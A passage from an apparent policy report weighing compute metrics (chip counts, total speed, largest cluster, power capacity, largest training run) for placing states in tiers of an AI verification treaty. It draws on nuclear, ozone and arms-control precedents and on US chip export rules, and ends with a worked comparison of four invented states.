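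Compute totals may come to track frontier work more closely. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a 20% share and kept growing at the faster rate, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast, because chip production may limit their growth long before then. The change would also be uneven across countries, since the total for a country whose chips run recommender systems would still reflect commercial use.

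### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

A treaty could separate training from inference by chip type if the two needed clearly different hardware. Their needs do differ in one respect, since training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read all the active parameters from memory and do one multiplication and one addition with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If it served a single user, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

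Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for all of them. But each conversation also has its own stored data about the earlier text, which grows with the conversation and which the chip must read again for every new token. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes memory bandwidth as especially important for long inputs and outputs. In pre-training, the whole text is available in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter thousands of times per reading. This makes arithmetic the main limit.

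The next table uses Blablová and Rahman's figures for every chip except the H20, whose figures come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 37 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 1,500 | 208 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 1,600 | 235 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3,200 | 235 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 281 |
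| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3,300 | 300 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 21% more memory bandwidth. China has about 1.5 million H20s, so its total depends heavily on which measure is used. Together with the two Ascend models, the A100 family and the H800, they provide 1.14 million H100e by arithmetic speed. By memory bandwidth, the same chips would equal about 3.0 million H100s, and the H20s' share would rise from 20% to 60%.

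A forecast of China's chip acquisitions in 2026 shows a similar gap. The total is about 320,000 B300-equivalents when chips are weighted by training performance, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000, but 670,000 when they are weighted by inference performance. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip, about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Nvidia's H200 is forecast to provide about 60% of the training total. It has about 40% of the B300's arithmetic speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth, which explains part of the difference. If a tier boundary were 500,000 B300-equivalents, the choice of weighting would determine whether the estimate fell above or below it.

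A second metric based on bandwidth would therefore identify states with many H20s, but it would not show how any state used its chips. Apart from the H20, all the chips in the table perform between 208 and 300 operations per byte, and companies use most of them both to train models and to serve customers. A state that served customers on a million H100s would have the same ratio as one that trained models on them.

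In China, the choice of chips for training and inference also depends on software. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, although the Ascend 910C's ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth is much closer to the H100's than to the H20's. Developers complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented, which can't be seen from a chip's speed or bandwidth.

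Unusual chip designs would distort a bandwidth metric further. Nvidia has licensed technology from Groq, a company whose inference chips keep their memory on the processor. One such chip has a memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. It would count as about 45 H100s if the treaty included all memory, and as zero if it included only separate high-bandwidth memory.

Bandwidth is more useful as a supplementary figure. If a state's total were much higher by bandwidth than by arithmetic speed, the treaty body would know that many of the state's chips were best suited to inference. Whether the state should then be placed in a lighter tier depends on how easily it could use those chips for frontier research.

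### Whether inference hardware can do frontier research

Companies can quickly switch hardware between training models and serving customers. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A data center could serve customers by day and train a model by night, with no change detectable by satellite.

The chips don't have to be identical either. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns Anthropic's jobs to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment, so a government that seized a mix of chips could not expect the same flexibility immediately.

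Slow chips can still train a large model if there are enough of them. The H20s in China have a combined speed of about 224,000 H100e. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could theoretically complete about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. In practice, they are spread across many owners and sites, and a developer would need far more H20s than H100s for the same run, with more connections between them.

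Much of the computation in frontier research is also inference, including generating synthetic data and most of reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35% of peak speed during pre-training but only 5 to 20% during reinforcement learning, because inference makes less use of the arithmetic circuits. For that work, the H100e score of a chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed understates its relative usefulness.

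When an AI agent writes and tests code for the next model, that research runs as inference. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A fixed number of H100e could therefore support much more agent research than a year earlier.

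Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. Whether these chips are counted could change estimates of the two developers' compute by 10 to 25%. But contracts impose this limit, and the host government might override them in an emergency.

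Some chips have technical limits that no order can remove. A few startups build a particular model's design directly into the circuits, so the chip cannot train a different model. Huawei's chips are less clear-cut. In mid-2025, every publicly disclosed training run on Huawei's hardware that Blablová and Rahman knew of used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier training. Yet the Chinese company iFlytek had reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are beginning to train them. A treaty that exempted these chips as inference hardware would soon have had to withdraw the exemption.

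The main obstacle to a company moving most of its inference chips to training is lost revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If it made this move, it would lose much of that revenue, and customers would go to its competitors. When Anthropic limited use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. A government that thought a frontier model was vital to its security might accept such losses.

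The evidence favors counting inference chips in full unless they are physically unable to train models. If states could subtract chips that they declared for inference, they would have a reason to relabel research as customer service, and inspectors would need job records to detect this. Reports on how companies divide their compute, such as those Lifland proposes, would still help the treaty body decide which sites to examine, but they shouldn't reduce a state's total.

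### How much training compute explains

So far, the argument has assumed that compute produces capability. The broadest recent test of this comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

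log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The scores are adjusted for random guessing. A tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69%. The period effect captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer effect captures a company's own methods and data, and the remainder covers everything particular to one model.

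The share that compute explains depends on which models the researchers compare:

| Comparison | Share explained by training compute |
|---|---|
| Differences among all 809 models | 32% |
| Differences among 122 models from major developers | 45% |
| Performance of the best models | about 80–90% |

The last figure measures something different from the other two. It comes from dividing the predicted performance of a period's best model among the four components. Compute accounted for 77% of the predicted performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start, and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end.

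The log-odds rose by 2.5 between these two models. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3, so compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. This is the most relevant result for a treaty because it concerns the best models rather than the hundreds of small ones.

This result also depends on weak data. Mertens and colleagues took their compute figures for large proprietary models from outside estimates on the website LifeArchitect. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch's records in mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 had used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution from compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the improvement. When they repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, compute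 remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

Most of the 809 models are not independent products. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models were versions of 211 base models. When someone fine-tuned a downloaded model, the researchers usually assigned it the compute of the original. That is reasonable for explaining a model's score, but the original's compute is weak evidence of what hardware the maker of the new version has.

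The study also left out ten reasoning models, which use extra inference to work through a problem before answering, because the researchers could not measure that extra compute. When they added these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although that was still the largest factor. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so the 80 to 90% figure may be too high for late 2026.

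OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A treaty body that ranked developers only by their largest training run would have missed the progress from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### Algorithms, distillation and the lag of open models

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same score with less compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared methods became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods in their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate Scher and colleagues use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says more recent data suggest a much faster rate.

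Differences between models are larger still. Within the same company, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the study period. These gains were mostly in small models far below the frontier, where developers have more room to experiment.

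The gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments and attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, and later trained models on more data relative to their size. Both changes help more as the compute budget grows. If so, a state with little hardware would benefit less than average from published algorithms, which strengthens the case for hardware metrics at the frontier.

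A capable model doesn't always need a frontier-sized training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier, were trained with about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each around a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.

Distillation explains how some small runs do so well, because part of the small model's ability comes from compute that another developer used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its main estimate of algorithmic progress because they would blur the relationship between compute and capability. The paper measures that relationship in families of models that developers trained in the same way, then attributes improvement at a given level of compute to better algorithms.

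Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using this technique by collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude. Denain and Wu considered whether such copying affects how companies divide their spending. A company that can learn from leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to show whether copying has this effect.

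Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are close behind the leaders. On Epoch AI's combined capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months and the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven.

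Downloading such a model doesn't give a state the ability to develop one, so these lags matter mainly for the states where the developers are based. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison. The company spent about $216 million on R&D compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, enough to rent roughly 8,000 to 16,000 H100-class chips for a year at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A state with only these chips would have been well inside the lighter tier if the boundary were 100,000 H100e.

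This example is limited because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more than a year later, probably after a large increase in its budget, and because the spending figure leaves out hardware that Z.ai owned. Even so, the four-month lag seems short given the difference in resources. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in its reporting year. Something other than compute must therefore have made up for part of the difference, such as published methods, distillation or less spending on ideas that fail.

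A small budget seems more useful for following the leaders than for overtaking them, because most of the followers' advantages depend on someone else having already found out what works. A placement metric based on compute would therefore be better at identifying states that could extend the frontier than states that could reach its current level a few months later. A treaty meant to prevent any state from matching today's models would need a much lower boundary. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this boundary would have to keep falling, because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

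### Ranking the five metrics

On this evidence alone, leaving aside how easily outsiders can measure each metric, the order is:

1. Largest training run. The research on individual models supports this metric directly, and serving customers does not increase it. Its main failures are distilled models, gains from reasoning at inference time, and cases like GPT-5.
2. Total computing speed. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning take up most of R&D compute, and developers can spread them over many sites, so the whole stock matters. The stock also includes every commercial chip, and in most countries these probably outnumber the ones used for frontier research.
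3. Largest single cluster. A large cluster shows that someone could attempt a large run, but it leaves out the rest of the compute that a developer needs for research. It would also rank Malaysia, which hosts one very large campus, above China.
4. Data-center power capacity, counting AI data centers only. This is an indirect measure of total speed, with an added error because some chips do more computing per watt than others. If ordinary data centers count too, power belongs in last place.
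5. Number of installed accelerators. A count ignores chip speed, so it can fall when a state modernizes its hardware, even as the state's ability to train improves.

The first and last places in the ranking are fairly secure, but the order of total speed and the largest cluster is much less certain. Frontier pre-training still takes place mainly in giant clusters, so the largest cluster would deserve second place if pre-training became a larger share of R&D again. If agents and reinforcement learning continue to take up more of the compute, total speed's lead over the largest cluster will grow.

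None of these studies tests whether a country's total compute predicts the capability of the models developed there, which is the comparison a treaty needs. They compare models or companies, while a country's total also depends on a rule for attributing compute to countries, which model-level studies don't need. Such a test would also have very few useful cases, because most leading models come from two countries. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on GPU clusters, the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China, and the best Chinese models trail by months, which is consistent with a loose link between compute and capability. But two countries are too few to show whether a state with half of China's compute would be one year behind or five, and a tier boundary would probably fall in that range.

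## How earlier treaties and export rules sorted states

No treaty has used computing power to decide a state's duties. Several older treaties used other quantities, such as kilograms of uranium or tonnes of refrigerant, and their records show where such rules fail. The closest precedent for compute is a US export rule from January 2025, which the government dropped before enforcing it.

### Small quantities of nuclear material

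The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Many of these states have almost no nuclear material and can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection procedures. According to an IAEA guide, more than 100 states have such a protocol, and it remains in effect only while the state meets the eligibility criteria.

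Under the original text, a state had to stay below fixed amounts of material: 1 kg of plutonium or enriched uranium (adjusted for enrichment), 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of thorium. The agency's standard agreement converts these amounts into "effective kilograms", in which ten tonnes of natural uranium equal one kilogram of plutonium. H100-equivalents similarly convert quantities of different chips into a common unit.

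The state also could not have nuclear material in a "facility". The Arms Control Association explains that this meant a reactor, a fuel plant or any other place that customarily used more than one effective kilogram.

Both conditions had a flaw. States with a protocol did not have to disclose their inventory, so the IAEA had to take their eligibility largely on trust. And a state could build a reactor for years and still qualify, because a reactor contains no nuclear material until the operator brings in fuel. *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005) reports that such a state had to give only six months' notice before introducing the material. Other states had to provide design information as soon as they decided to build.

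According to the IAEA, its board agreed in 2005 that the protocols, then in force with 76 states, were a weakness of the inspection system. The revised text, reproduced by the IAEA, is unavailable to any state with an existing or planned facility. States that still qualify must report their material and provide early design information, and the agency may inspect them.

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol while it built a research reactor in Riyadh, and did not announce until 2023 that it would give the protocol up. An AI treaty should therefore include a way to change the tier rules without every affected state's consent.

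A metric that counted only installed accelerators would leave the same gap. A government could spend years building a gigawatt data center campus, stay in the lightest tier until the chips arrived, and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP within days of switching them on. Counting planned sites would give inspectors time to prepare, but it would also include projects that are delayed or never built, like Khazna's delayed site in the UAE. A signed contract for chips or a grid connection would be a better trigger for counting a site than an announcement.

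### Consumption per head in the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay its first obligations by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg per person per year of the substances in Annex A, mainly CFCs and halons. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone.

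The per-head figure suited a treaty meant to be fair to poor countries, but it did not identify the countries with the largest effect on the atmosphere. A country of 1.2 billion people could consume up to 360,000 tonnes a year and stay within the threshold. China, already a major CFC producer in the 1990s, qualified easily.

A per-head compute metric would do worse. China's official total of 2.2 million H100e is about 1.6 per thousand people, while Malaysia would have about 6.5 per thousand from the DayOne campus alone.

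A developing country above the 0.3 kg consumption limit could enter the lenient group if it fell below the limit before January 1, 1999. After that date, countries could no longer qualify by cutting consumption, and moves between the groups became political. Meetings of the parties decided which countries counted as developing, usually on request. Slovenia, Malta and Cyprus asked to leave the group as they joined or prepared to join the European Union, while Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan applied to enter it. Few countries volunteered for stricter duties, and South Korea and Singapore are still in the lenient group although both have become rich.

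If an AI treaty placed states once and moved them to a stricter tier only at their own request, they would probably not ask either. Malaysia, which ranked near the bottom in the 2023 census of cloud regions, would have had no reason to request a new placement when DayOne built its data center campus there.

The treaty also used the 0.3 kg figure to limit consumption within the lenient group. A country in that group later had to freeze its CFC consumption at its 1995 to 1997 average or at 0.3 kg per head, whichever was lower. It therefore needed a figure below 0.3 kg to stay in the group, but gained from a higher figure within that limit because it could then use more CFCs after the freeze. An AI treaty would create a similar conflict if the same number determined a state's tier and how many chips it could keep.

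Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their production, imports and exports of controlled chemicals to its secretariat every year. A committee of parties questions those that miss deadlines or exceed their limits, but no inspectors visit factories. The main independent check is atmospheric measurement. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for about five years, although countries had declared almost no production. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then closed illegal producers.

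For AI chips, production at a handful of factories gives a similar check on the world total. If states together declared 15 million H100e and the factories had shipped 20 million, the treaty body would know that 5 million were missing, but not which state had them. Chips also give off no gas that investigators could trace to a region.

### The reactor lists in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sorts states with almost no measurement. It can enter into force only after the 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The annex lists the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and appeared in either the IAEA's April 1996 list of power reactors or its December 1995 list of research reactors.

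Outsiders could easily check whether a state had a reactor, which is a sign of nuclear capability, and nobody had to estimate its size. The drafters also used existing lists from fixed dates, so no state could remove itself by closing a reactor or disputing a figure.

This simplicity made the list too broad and too rigid. Bangladesh and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo are on it because they had research reactors, although neither was close to building a bomb. Belarus and the UAE now run nuclear power plants but are not on the list, because they started them more than twenty years after it was fixed. The treaty is still not in force because several listed states have not ratified it. This is due more to the decision to give each of the 44 states a veto than to how the drafters chose them.

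A comparable test for AI could be whether a state hosts a data center above 100 MW. Two governments that disagreed over whether a site had 300 or 400 MW would still agree that the state met the test. But the reactor lists were nearly complete, while Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. States would also contest a list more fiercely if it determined inspections and not just whose signature was needed. The treaty body would have to compile its own list and update it every year, or the list would soon omit states that had since built large data centers, just as the fixed list of reactor states omits Belarus.

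### Missile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union chose what to limit partly by what satellites could photograph. In 1972 they signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Most launchers were either tubes in submarines or underground silos, which took a long time to build and couldn't be moved. Missiles and warheads were the real danger, but either side could store them indoors. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its own launchers.

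The number of launchers soon became a poor guide to the number of warheads, because both sides fitted several warheads to one missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the Soviet SS-18 could carry ten. A silo for either counted as one launcher, the same as a silo for an older missile with a single warhead. Similarly, a count of accelerators is a poor guide to computing capacity, and a limit in megawatts allows more computation as chips become more efficient.

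SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted launchers by missile type. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, regardless of what it held. The Soviet Union also agreed to count all the silos at two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as multiple-warhead launchers, since American satellites could not distinguish them from single-warhead launchers there. These rules sometimes overstated a side's forces, but both governments accepted them to avoid arguing about each silo.

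In 1991 START I went further and assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. Inspectors could visit a sample of missiles to check that none carried more. A treaty annex that gives every accelerator model a fixed score in H100e would work much the same way. The SALT II rule also supports counting inference chips in full if they can train models, because it is much easier to establish what a type of hardware can do than what each unit is doing.

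### The dispute over 150 kilotons

A more troublesome conversion arose from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the same two governments agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons underground. Foreign seismometers could record the shock of a test, but analysts had to convert its magnitude into yield with a formula like this:

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

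The constant *a* depends on the rock. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk is colder, so an explosion there produced a stronger signal at distant stations than an equally large one in Nevada. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests, but a formula fitted to those tests overestimated Soviet yields.

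If the difference in rock added 0.35 magnitude units and *b* was 0.8, both realistic values, the Nevada formula would overstate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8), or about 2.7. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would then appear to be about 410 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit when correctly adjusted for the rock.

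Estimating a data center's computing speed from its power involves about as much error as estimating an underground nuclear test's yield from its seismic signal, since Stargate Abilene has 2.6 times as much computing speed per megawatt as Horinger by Epoch AI's estimates. Outsiders can easily detect the power use or the seismic signal from far away, but the uncertainty comes from the chips in the building or the rock under the test site, which they cannot see.

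The 1974 treaty's remedy was for each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests from each testing area, so that analysts could adjust their formulas. But this exchange would happen only after ratification, and doubts about verification were one reason the United States did not ratify. The deadlock lasted until 1988, when the two governments let each other's scientists measure an explosion at close range, once in Nevada and once at Semipalatinsk. A new protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

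Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this deadlock by calibrating before anyone signs. Each major state could open a few data centers for visitors to record the chips, the IT power and the cooling equipment. But this calibration would go out of date much faster than a seismic one, because chips keep becoming more efficient while the rock beneath Semipalatinsk stays the same. At the pace seen in Omaha, a conversion rate based on new buildings would be too low by a factor of four for buildings opened three years later.

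### Country tiers in US chip export rules

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, came closest to sorting states by compute. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could obtain advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely cut off. All other countries had a limit on the chips they could obtain, stated in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip speed.

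BIS chose the allies by asking whether their governments prevented chips from being diverted to other countries, and whether their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members. BIS used no measured quantity to group countries, and applied numerical limits only after the groups were set. The table converts the framework's main limits to H100 equivalents, at 15,824 TPP per H100.

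| Limit outside the allied and embargoed groups | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders under a license exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country, total through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

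The national cap of 790 million TPP excluded chips belonging to approved companies, because BIS wanted to steer large purchases toward companies that accepted its security conditions. Several such companies could operate in one country. Two of them could have installed 640,000 H100s by 2027 in a country whose own allocation was 50,000. An AI treaty that used the figure to measure national compute would therefore have to count the chips that the framework left out.

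BIS set the company limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need and raised them eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but it kept the country limit fixed. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s could complete about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the same allocation would fall 25-fold relative to the frontier in two years. A tier boundary that rises on a published schedule avoids this decline, but the schedule depends on a forecast of the frontier that may be wrong.

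SIA (2025), the trade association of American chip companies, called the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that officials had written it without consulting the industry. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticizes the rule for burdening companies and for harming relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". States can resent their tier as much as the duties that come with it. A treaty would offend fewer states if each could see which measurement determined its tier and what would move it to another.

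### What the United States tried in 2026

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China, with limits on chip performance and the number sold. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that BIS would consider licenses for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). A limit set as a ratio needs no scheduled increases because it grows with the market. The equivalent for verification tiers would be a boundary set at a share of the world's computing power.

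A draft rule that leaked in March would have graded duties by the size of a purchase. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarizes reports by Reuters and Bloomberg:

- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (about 2,500 H100e): a simpler review, with some exemptions.
- Up to 100,000 chips: possibly assurances from the buyer's government.
- Close to 200,000 chips (about 500,000 H100e): possibly on-site inspections by American officials as well.
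- More than 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country: approval only for allies that made strict security commitments and invested in American AI infrastructure.

The draft US rule on global AI chip permits is the closest any government has come to a series of increasing duties that ends in inspection, although each step applied to a company's purchase, not a state's total. Critics objected to its worldwide reach. According to Fudan University, the former US official Saif Khan suspected that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the draft on March 13.

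The rule BIS issued on November 19, 2026 has a single threshold. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the 2025 framework and requires a license for chips going to any data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together if they share work as a single unit.

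This rule attributes compute based on use. It is a reversal for BIS, which had treated cloud computing as outside export controls since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The 90,000 H100e that Aolani Cloud planned to rent to ByteDance in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the new threshold. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

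Satellites can't check this threshold, because 760 H100s need less than 1 MW and images don't show who is renting them. BIS relies on chip sellers and data-center operators to investigate their customers, and can punish companies that knowingly break the rule. A treaty body would not have that power unless member states gave it some. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so officials will need evidence of what the chips are computing as well as who is renting them.

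BIS still sorts countries by judgment. The November rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Malaysia hosts one of the world's largest AI campuses, but BIS does not give the campus's size as its reason for including the country.

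## From a measurement to a tier

A treaty body needs a rule whose result every member can check, unlike an export-control office, which can group countries by judgment because it answers only to its own government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare a quantity with a set value, and entities above it face more scrutiny. It also describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators worry about and what they can measure, and verification tiers need the same kind of compromise.

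### The five metrics against the three tests

| Metric | Measurable from outside? | Hard to misreport? | Follows frontier capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed accelerators | Partly. Sales records can separate countries that differ tenfold, but not by a third. | Partly. A registry would reveal missing new chips, but not chips it never listed. | Poorly. The count can fall when a state modernizes. |
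| Total computing speed | Partly. It has the errors of the chip count, plus doubts about the speed of domestic chips. | Partly. Inspectors can check a list of chips by model and site, but not a bare total. | Fairly well. Fast chips weigh more, but chips that only serve customers count too. |
| Largest single cluster | Partly. Satellites show large campuses, but not the links between them. | Poorly. Operators can change which sites work together. | Fairly well among the largest sites, and less well as training spreads across sites. |
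| Data-center power capacity | Well for large sites, usually within a factor of 1.4. | Fairly well. Cooling equipment can contradict a low figure, but a finished hall may be empty. | Poorly. Efficiency varies and keeps rising, and ordinary data centers use power too. |
| Largest training run | Poorly. Only job records, machines or staff can confirm it. | Poorly. A state can leave a run out of its declaration. | Best of the five, despite distillation and better algorithms. |

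Power capacity does best on the first two tests, and the largest run does best on the third. Total computing speed is not the best on any test, but it passes them all, so it is the best choice if a treaty uses only one number.

### Four invented states

The differences between the metrics are easier to see with numbers. Consider four states:

- State A has leading AI developers and 10 million H100e, with 1.2 million of them in its largest cluster.
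- State B hosts 1.5 million H100e, including 1 million on one campus. A foreign cloud company owns all of them, and B has no developer of large models.
- State C has 1 million inference chips with a combined speed of 150,000 H100e. They serve customers from 50 equal sites without fast links.
- State D has 20,000 H100e at one site at home. Its leading developer rents another 300,000 on B's campus for a frontier training run.

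Assume that A and B use Nvidia's B300, C uses the H20 and D's home site uses the H100, and that servers and networking add half to the chips' own power. Epoch AI rates the B300 at about 2.5 H100e and 1,400 watts, the H20 at about 0.15 H100e and 400 watts, and the H100 at 1 H100e and 700 watts. That gives the B300 about 1,190 H100e per megawatt, which is close to the rate at Colossus 2 and somewhat better than the world average, as expected for new chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the draw of 15 million H100e worldwide at more than 10 GW before overheads, so the average is at most 1,000 H100e per megawatt once servers and networking are included.

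Each frontier run occupies its whole cluster for 90 days at 40% utilization, using 16-bit numbers. C's companies have only adapted foreign models, using at most 10^23 FLOP. To make the metrics comparable, the next table sets each boundary at the value that 250,000 H100s would produce. Hardware counts toward the state where it is located, and a run counts toward the developer's home state.

| Metric | A | B | C | D | Boundary | Upper tier |
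|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4 million | 600,000 | 1 million | 20,000 | 250,000 | A, B, C |
| Total speed (H100e) | 10 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 | A, B |
| Largest cluster (H100e) | 1.2 million | 1 million | 3,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 | A, B |
| IT power (MW) | 8,400 | 1,260 | 600 | 21 | 260 | A, B, C |
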